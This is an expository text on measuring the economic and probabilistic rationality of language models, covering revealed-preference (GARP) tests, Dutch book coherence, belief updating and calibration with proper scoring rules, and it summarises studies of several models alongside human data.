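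The test becomes much stronger with more budgets but weaker with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices keep varying. In their two-budget example, a random chooser passes 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% with three.

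The reason is that random spending over many goods tends to be fairly even, which makes the bundle expensive at other prices. Suppose an agent spends $4.50 on rice and $4.50 on beans in week 2. In week 1, when rice cost twice as much and beans half as much, the same food would have cost $9 for the rice and $2.25 for the beans, or $11.25 in total. A cycle of revealed preferences requires at least one bundle to be skewed towards the goods that were cheap in some other week. Random choices are often skewed like this with two goods but rarely with twenty.

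Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation similar to that in grocery purchases in Denver. With ten budgets, more than 90% of random choosers passed once there were nine goods. With fifty budgets and twenty goods, 95% still passed. A popular design sets each new budget so that the last purchase is just affordable. It was worse at detecting random choosers than random prices were. With ten goods, 97% passed under this design, compared with 77% under random prices.

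Andrews suggests that GARP tests may be more demanding in richer settings, where language models can supply far more data than people. This is probably true if the evaluator adds budgets, but adding only goods could make the test nearly impossible to fail. One remedy is to test a stronger hypothesis, such as that the agent has a separate utility function for each group of goods. With 24 goods and ten budgets, Crawford and Tian found that this reduced the pass rate for random choosers from 99.96% to at most 73% with three groups, and to at most 7% with six. But a consistent agent could still fail this test if what it wants from one group depends on what it has from another.

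### How people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a position on a budget line. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received €0.25 a point for one randomly chosen round.

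| | Participants | Simulated random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCEI | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| Share with no violations | 22.8% | 0% |

People were therefore much more consistent than chance, but most violated GARP. There is no natural threshold for being close enough to consistent. Varian suggested 0.95, and 45.2% of the participants scored above that.

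A harder experiment gave similar results. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports data from 154 people who each chose from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870.

In the Dutch study, younger participants and those with more education or income scored higher on average, by no more than about 5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues also found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. The association remained when they controlled for income, education and other likely influences. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer. The estimate also treats equal differences in the CCEI as equally important, which Echenique disputes.

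A participant can also be consistent and still choose badly. Anyone who always puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect CCEI of 1, even though the red account is often cheaper and just as likely to pay. Choi and colleagues detected such mistakes by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped. Suppose blue points cost 2 and red points cost 1, and a participant buys 4 blue and 1 red. The mirror image is 1 blue and 4 red when blue costs 1 and red costs 2. Together the two choices violate GARP, with the same numbers as in the rice and beans example. The original choice was a mistake because 1 blue and 4 red would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for less, so it violated stochastic dominance. With the mirror images included, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

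### Language models on two goods

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods. They repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They also tested 347 Americans, some on the standard version and others on two variations.

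| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard version | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 options to choose from | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The standard version was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But GPT-3.5's consistency scores fell in two variations of the task. One reworded the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left the budgets unchanged. People's scores also fell in both variations, but by less.

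Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to choose the midpoint of the budget line when the wording was unfamiliar, because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in its training data. This can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that always chose the midpoint, spending half its budget on each good, would satisfy GARP perfectly and buy less of a good whenever its relative price rose. With the reworded prices, GPT-3.5's purchases of risky assets barely responded to prices, and when it shared money with a stranger, it tended to buy relatively more of whichever share had become more expensive.

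Larger models have since overcome at least some of this weakness. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Average CCEI, choices about risk | Standard version | All 25 questions in one prompt | 21 options to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
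| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The large models also scored at least 0.994 in every version when they divided money between themselves and someone else. Assigned roles, such as an occupation, had no significant effect on any model's score, though Andrews cites a study by Wen in which they did. Raising the temperature to as high as 1 also made little difference, both in this study and in the one on GPT-3.5, so variable answers seem to matter less here than in the pairwise tests.

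In the standard version, each model could see its earlier answers, so these scores don't show how consistent a model would be without that help, such as when a client asks each question in a separate session. Buchanan and Foster's 2026 test of newer models used separate questions, but it compared pairs of portfolios, not budgets.

### Moral questions with prices

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied GARP to moral opinions. He asked 39 models how acceptable it is, on a scale from 0 to 5, to:

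- withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings;
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
- use personal data without consent for a large social benefit;
- put a few people at risk to save many;
- restrict individual freedom to improve general welfare.

In each of 161 rounds, every model picked one of 100 sets of answers to all five questions. The sets met a constraint like a budget, so agreeing more strongly with one statement might require agreeing less with another. Some of the "prices" were negative, which let a model raise two answers at once. This matters because nobody wants to agree with everything as strongly as possible, whereas a shopper usually wants more of each good.

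The 100 options were a random selection, so they might not include a model's preferred answer, and even a consistent model could then commit a violation. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency score with the scores of simulated agents that chose at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random agents, and two of those scored higher than 99%.

Seror emphasises that every provider had at least one model among the seven that passed, but the other 32 models did not do clearly better than chance. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed. Seven is well above that, so some of the models probably did have fairly stable preferences, but one or two of the passes could easily be luck. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, and it would be surprising for such a tiny model to have stable moral views.

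The seven models' estimated ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. A model could produce this pattern by always choosing the option nearest the middle of the scale. That preference is consistent, but it is hardly a moral position. Seror also warns that consistent answers may only superficially mimic moral discourse.

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* tested people's intuitive moral judgements against GARP in 21 scenarios, where a participant could commit up to 152 violations. It found the judgements coherent.

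### Simple rules with perfect scores

An agent that always spends half its budget on each good maximises the product of the two quantities. Suppose it has 9 dollars and spends s dollars on rice and 9 − s on beans. The product of the quantities is s(9 − s) divided by the product of the prices, and it is largest when s = 4.50, whatever the prices are. The agent therefore gets a CCEI of 1 on any set of budgets, although it never has to compare two bundles.

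Living things can also pass without much thought. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered worms with only 302 neurons two kinds of bacteria in varying relative abundance. The worms' choices were consistent with GARP. Katzen and colleagues stress that such consistency neither requires nor proves reasoning.

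The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's food choices on the standard version imply that it would spend about two thirds of its points on whichever food was half the price of the other, so it was not simply splitting its budget in half. But these preferences were very similar from one run to the next, and much more uniform than people's, so it could have been following a different simple rule.

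The bank that wants an AI agent to manage portfolios therefore needs more evidence than a high CCEI. An agent that puts half of every client's money into each of two funds would score a perfect 1, whether the client was a 25-year-old saving for retirement or a widow who needed the money next year. The evaluator can detect this by giving the agent the same budgets for different clients and checking whether the allocations change.

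## Dutch books: stated probabilities that guarantee a loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at an agent's stated probabilities that loses the agent money however events turn out. It exposes inconsistent beliefs in roughly the way a money pump exposes inconsistent preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in a 1926 essay, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem based on it in 1937. The theorem gives evaluators an unusually thorough test of language models. But philosophers still disagree about why an agent that fails the test is irrational, especially if it never intends to bet.

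### Probabilities as prices

The argument treats a stated probability as a price. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance, the forecaster's fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise is 70 cents. The forecaster should be willing to buy the ticket for 70 cents or less and to sell it for 70 cents or more.

Suppose the forecaster also gives no rain a 50% chance. A trader can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If its probabilities were 30% and 50%, the trader would buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect $1.

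Probabilities must obey three rules: none is negative, a certain event has a probability of 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. An agent that breaks any of these rules is open to a Dutch book. For example, an agent that gives a certain event a 90% chance will accept 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, so it is sure to lose 10 cents.

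### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it can be extended to a probability measure. A probability measure gives a probability to every event that can be built from the events in question, and obeys the three rules. The agent need not have stated all these probabilities.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the stated probabilities extend to a probability measure. Under that measure, every ticket has an expected profit of zero at the agent's prices, and so does any combination of tickets. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected profit, so no such combination exists.

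The theorem covers the whole set of probabilities, so it can reveal faults that comparing pairs would miss. Suppose three candidates are competing for two seats, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance of winning one. Any two of these probabilities are consistent. But exactly two candidates will win, so all three should add up to 2, not 2.1. A trader can sell the forecaster a ticket on each candidate for $2.10 in total and pay out only $2.

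### The largest guaranteed profit

To measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is, Andrews proposes computing the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. List the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's probability for event i is pᵢ, and the trader buys bᵢ tickets on it, where a negative number means selling. The largest guaranteed profit is then

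L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the trader's profit in outcome j, and the trader chooses bets to maximise the profit in the worst outcome. The total stake is limited because the trader could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In the election example, the trader does best by selling a third of a ticket on each candidate, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

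This profit also equals the distance from the agent's forecast to the nearest coherent one, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. In the election example, lowering each probability from 70% to 66.7% makes the forecast coherent, and 3.3 percentage points is the smallest change that works.

The proof that the two numbers are equal introduces an opponent who chooses how likely each outcome is, trying to keep the trader's expected profit low. For any set of bets, the opponent does best by making the trader's worst outcome certain, so the trader's problem is unchanged. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the trader does equally well if the opponent chooses first. The trader's best reply is then to stake everything on the event whose stated probability is furthest from the opponent's, which earns an expected profit equal to that difference. The opponent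 therefore chooses the coherent forecast whose largest difference from the agent's is as small as possible.

This also proves the other half of de Finetti's theorem. If an agent's probabilities are incoherent, they are a positive distance from every coherent forecast, and the trader can make a guaranteed profit equal to the smallest such distance. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives a similar proof and credits the result to earlier work on measuring incoherence.

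In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Stated probability | Trader's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys 1/3 of a ticket |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys 1/3 of a ticket |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells 1/3 of a ticket |

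The first two events can't both happen, and together they make up the third, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. The trader receives 0.8167/3 for the ticket it sells and pays 0.7833/3 for the two it buys, which leaves about 0.011. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third of a dollar on one of the tickets it bought and pays out the same amount on the ticket it sold. Otherwise no ticket pays. The trader keeps the 0.011 either way. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 each and lowering the third by 0.011 would make them consistent.

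### Stock forecasts from fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025. Each model received the stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered each question in a separate session.

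The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For the Mistral model, at least one probability in a typical set would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models gave probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding could create a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain even the lowest average.

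The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The range is narrow partly because squaring shrinks errors. A probability 20 points from the true chance adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected score, while the unpredictability of daily returns adds much more to every model's score. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

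In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or two days, for example by asking for the chance that both stocks would rise. Adding events to a set can increase a trader's guaranteed profit but never reduce it, so they also compared sets of equal size. The model was still less coherent on the sets with stronger logical links.

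Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also made the model less coherent, in some cases raising the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The most harmful were a statement of optimism and a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Even a mention of drinking coffee that morning had a significant effect. Listing in the prompt how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and then apply its judgement made it much less coherent.

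Across five repetitions, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause. The model may not have taken the related events into account. When it saw all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit from betting against it fell almost to zero. A test that presents all the events together can therefore make an agent look more coherent than it is when clients ask one question per session.

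Training may also help explain why wording matters. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* considers a model trained on authors who disagree. Suppose half of them assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 60% of the formal text but only 40% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 60% chance in a formal conversation and 40% in a casual one. A trader can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents in the casual conversation, sell an identical ticket for 60 cents in the formal one, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

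### Small checks on real forecasting questions

The linear program works well for stock returns because the list of outcomes is short. But 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of answers, which is more than a quadrillion. For real forecasting questions, checking a few related probabilities at a time is more practical.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. They used questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles, and asked each one separately. They also measured a trader's guaranteed profit, but with prices that move as the trader buys, so errors near 0% and 100% count for more. Suppose one model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 50% and 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%. Both sums miss 100%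 by ten points, so the linear program gives the same profit for each pair, 0.05. Paleka and colleagues' measure gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Requirement | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
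| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check's correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets. The combined result for all ten checks is less impressive than it looks, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined. There were also few forecasters, so picking the best check after seeing the results probably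 exaggerates how well it would predict the accuracy of other models.

A forecaster can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to remove the trader's profit. It did better on the checks they used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is always a coherent set with a better total Brier score, but its answer to any particular question may be no better.

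### Beliefs that change over time

Dutch book arguments can also apply to how an agent revises its probabilities. Under the rule of *conditionalization*, an agent that learns E, and nothing more, should set its new probability for A to its earlier probability for A given E. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow's report will show high inflation, and an 80% chance of an interest rate rise if it does. But it plans to raise its probability of a rate rise to only 60% if it sees high inflation. Today, a trader sells it three tickets at prices that match its probabilities:

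| Ticket | Price today | Value if inflation is high | Value if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if inflation is high and rates rise | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0 |
| $0.80 if inflation isn't high | $0.40 | $0 | $0.80 |
| $0.20 if inflation is high | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The 60 cents in the first row is what the forecaster will accept for that ticket after it sees high inflation, so the trader buys the ticket back at that price. The forecaster loses 10 cents either way.

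As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the trader has to know the forecaster's plan. If the forecaster were going to overreact to the report, the trader would need to make the opposite bets. The argument therefore counts against planning to break the rule, but not against breaking it without a plan, because the trader then has no strategy that is sure to work. David Christensen objected more broadly that a husband and wife can disagree without either being irrational, even if a trader could profit from betting with both, and he argued that the same applies to one person's beliefs at different times.

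An agent that plans to update by conditionalization can't expect its probability to rise or fall on average. Suppose the forecaster gives a rate rise a 20% chance if inflation isn't high. Its probability today should then be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, the average of what it might believe tomorrow. If it plans to raise its probability only to 60% after high inflation, that average is 40%, so it expects its probability to fall. Under conditionalization, the agent's probability is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value.

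In 1984 van Fraassen defended a stronger principle, Reflection, which says that if you assume you will later give a claim probability r, your probability for it now, on that assumption, should be r. There is a Dutch book against anyone who violates Reflection too, but some violations are plainly reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes William Talbott's example of a woman who had spaghetti last night. In a year she will have forgotten that dinner, and because she eats spaghetti about one day in ten, she will give a 10% chance to having eaten it on that date. That is no reason for her to doubt now that she ate it. It is only reasonable to require an agent's expected future belief to match its present belief if the agent expects to learn from evidence without forgetting or losing its judgement.

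### Testing how language models update

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's beliefs drift when it receives no new evidence. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context, and read its probabilities for each option from its logits. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities should stay the same, but they drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers drawn from its normal responses removed most of the drift, and so did training it to match its later probabilities from the start.

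The unusual instruction may have caused some of this drift. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked normally but only 50% of the time when it answered repeatedly without the starting answers. Reducing the drift didn't always improve calibration. On the same questions, the five starting answers worsened calibration, raising the average error from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition is necessary for proper updating but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

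He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how beliefs change while a model reasons. They had a second model rate how strongly the first one believed a claim at the start and at the end of its reasoning. They then fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

across many questions. If changes can't be predicted from initial beliefs, β₁ should be zero. If β₁ is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% on one question and 50% on another will, on average, move 3 percentage points further upwards on the first. He and colleagues found positive values across many models, prompts and subjects, including forecasts and decisions about academic papers. They call this *belief entrenchment*, and found that it went with less accurate forecasts.

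Random errors in rating the initial beliefs can't explain a positive β₁. If a rating is too high by chance, the change from it to the final belief will look too low, which pushes β₁ below zero. A more serious problem is that the martingale condition concerns what the agent expects, whereas the fitted line describes what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to events that happen 90% of the time. Its probabilities will tend to rise as evidence arrives, even if it conditionalizes perfectly. A positive score could therefore come from inaccurate initial beliefs as well as from faulty updating, which may partly explain why the score predicts accuracy.

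*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models their starting probabilities. One task used invented classes of proteins, with randomly chosen probabilities that each class would produce each laboratory result. The models had to update their probabilities as results came in, and a program computed the correct answer. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When there was no exact formula, models that could run code found close approximations. Current models can update correctly when they have the relevant probabilities and can work through the calculation before answering, but they may not do so when a user casually mentions some news.

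### Does an agent have to take the bets?

An agent with incoherent probabilities can avoid losing money by refusing to bet, and most people rarely meet a trader who could exploit them. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss only illustrates a fault that is already there, a reading that goes back to Ramsey. In the stock example, the tickets on the two narrower ranges together pay the same as the ticket on the wider range. But the model's probabilities imply a value of 78.33 cents for the pair and 81.67 cents for the single ticket, so they are inconsistent even if nobody trades with the model.

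This reply assumes that the value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of its parts, which isn't always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would leave him without the fare. Christensen responds by considering an agent that cares only about money and values every dollar equally. He argues that if incoherent beliefs are faulty in such an agent, they are faulty in everyone. Critics reply that the fault may lie in the combination of those beliefs with that agent's preferences.

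Another option is to measure the bets in utility instead of dollars. But theorists usually define utility through a representation theorem, and Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that such a theorem already provides probabilities that obey the rules, so the Dutch book seems to add nothing.

The package objection matters less when an evaluator asks a model for probabilities directly than when she infers them from the bets an agent accepts. An answer of "78%" is a stated probability, and probabilities must follow the addition rule, so she can criticise answers that break this rule without assuming anything about how the model values money.

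Alan Hájek also noticed that the argument seems to work in reverse. If a set of bets guarantees that an incoherent agent loses, switching sides on every bet guarantees that it wins. He calls this a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

His solution is to remember that agents also accept bets at prices better than the ones they consider fair. A coherent agent that gives rain and no rain 50% each will buy both tickets for 40 cents each and make a sure 20 cents. Coherent agents can therefore have sure gains too, but only incoherent agents are exposed to a sure loss from bets they consider fair or better. Every bet a coherent agent accepts has an expected profit of at least zero by its own probabilities, and a package of such bets can't lose in every outcome.

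But some sure losses don't reveal anything unreasonable. A person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may sensibly give it less than a 100% chance of being true. She will lose any bet against it, because it is a necessary truth. Full coherence would require her to be certain of every mathematical truth, however hard it is to prove. Andrews and Sarkar's test avoids this problem because the relations between its events are simple.

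The argument also assumes that an agent acts on the probabilities it states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested this by inferring a model's belief from many different responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. For weak models it was a much poorer summary, so incoherence in their stated probabilities is weaker evidence about how they will act.

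An agent may have different prices for buying and selling. It might buy a ticket on rain for up to 30 cents, sell one for at least 50 cents, and refuse to trade in between. Peter Walley showed that an agent with such price intervals avoids a sure loss if and only if some coherent forecast lies within all of them. If the agent's intervals are 30% to 50% for rain and 40% to 60% for no rain, it is safe, because a forecast of 45% for rain and 55% for no rain fits both. If its intervals were 60% to 70% for rain and 50% to 60% for no rain, a trader could sell it both tickets for $1.10, and it would lose 10 cents whatever the weather, because only one ticket would pay $1.

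Probability intervals let an agent admit that it doesn't know, much as incomplete preferences let it decline to rank two options. But an agent that answers "between 0% and 100%" to every question is safe from Dutch books. An evaluator who accepts intervals should therefore report how wide they are, as well as whether a trader could use them to guarantee a profit.

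## Calibration and proper scoring rules

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so we test them by comparing them with what happened. The most familiar test is of *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on stated probabilities, but it is a poor test of skill, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing specific about the event being forecast. Statisticians therefore prefer to judge forecasters by *proper scoring rules*, which reward both honesty and knowledge.

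### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts forecasts into bins by the stated probability and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did this with KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. Each model gave its probability that the answer would turn out to be yes. With his ten bins merged into five, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 are:

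| Stated chance of yes | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, ignoring its sign and weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

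ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |average forecast in bin b − share that came true in bin b|

Here it is 0.103, or about 10 percentage points. But the answer depends on the bins:

| Number of equal-width bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.039 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. Merging two bins lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so it can lower the ECE but never raise it. An ECE therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the bins, and ECEs from studies that use different bins are hard to compare.

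Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If every distinct forecast has its own bin, an honest forecaster has one event per bin. The share that came true in each bin is then either 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least 1/3, so the ECE is at least 1/3 even though every forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a single large bin and an ECE close to zero, so forecasters can lower their ECE by ignoring differences they know about.

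### Scores that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can always minimise its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports x. Its expected penalty is

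p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports x has an expected Brier penalty of (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (x − p)² is zero only when x = p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when the forecaster reports p, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes 60% and announces 65%. This raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

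A scoring rule can look just as sensible and still reward lying. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes p and reports x expects a penalty of p + (1 − 2p)x. This falls steadily as x rises whenever p is above 50%. A forecaster who believes 60% therefore expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%. Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, since the same forecaster expects to do equally well with 51% or 99%.

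The *logarithmic score* is the other common strictly proper rule. Its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 100%, the Brier penalty rises only to 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

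Both guarantees apply only to a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, because bold forecasts are more likely to come first even if they score worse on average.

### Three forecasters over 100 days

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 50% every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. B says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5 of them. Forecaster C divides the days into the same two groups but says 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

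| | Forecasts | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 100% or 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but a farmer deciding when to cut hay learns nothing from it. C gives the right answer on 90 days out of 100, but it is miscalibrated because it rains on only 90% of the days when C is certain of rain. The ECE still ranks A above C, and it gives A and B the same score.

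In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that explain this:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- *Calibration error* is the squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, averaged over all days.
- *Resolution* is the squared gap between the frequency of rain on those days and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is high when the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.
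- *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency of rain multiplied by the frequency of dry days. It depends on the weather and not on the forecaster.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The split follows from the algebra that proved honest forecasts optimal. If it rains on a fraction r of the days with forecast f, the average penalty on those days is (f − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term is the calibration error. The second term, averaged over all days, equals the uncertainty minus the resolution.

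Anyone who keeps C's record can easily correct C's forecasts by reading "100%" as 90% and "0%" as 10%, which gives B's forecasts. Relabelling can't help A, who always gives the same number. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that this kind of correction works even without hindsight. Their method replaces each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error, whatever the weather.

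The logarithmic score gives a different result for C. A averages 0.69 and B 0.33, but C's average is infinite because C was certain and wrong on ten days. Which result is right depends on what people do with the forecasts. C's certainty hardly matters to the farmer, but an investor who borrowed heavily because of C's "100%" would be ruined on the first of those ten days.

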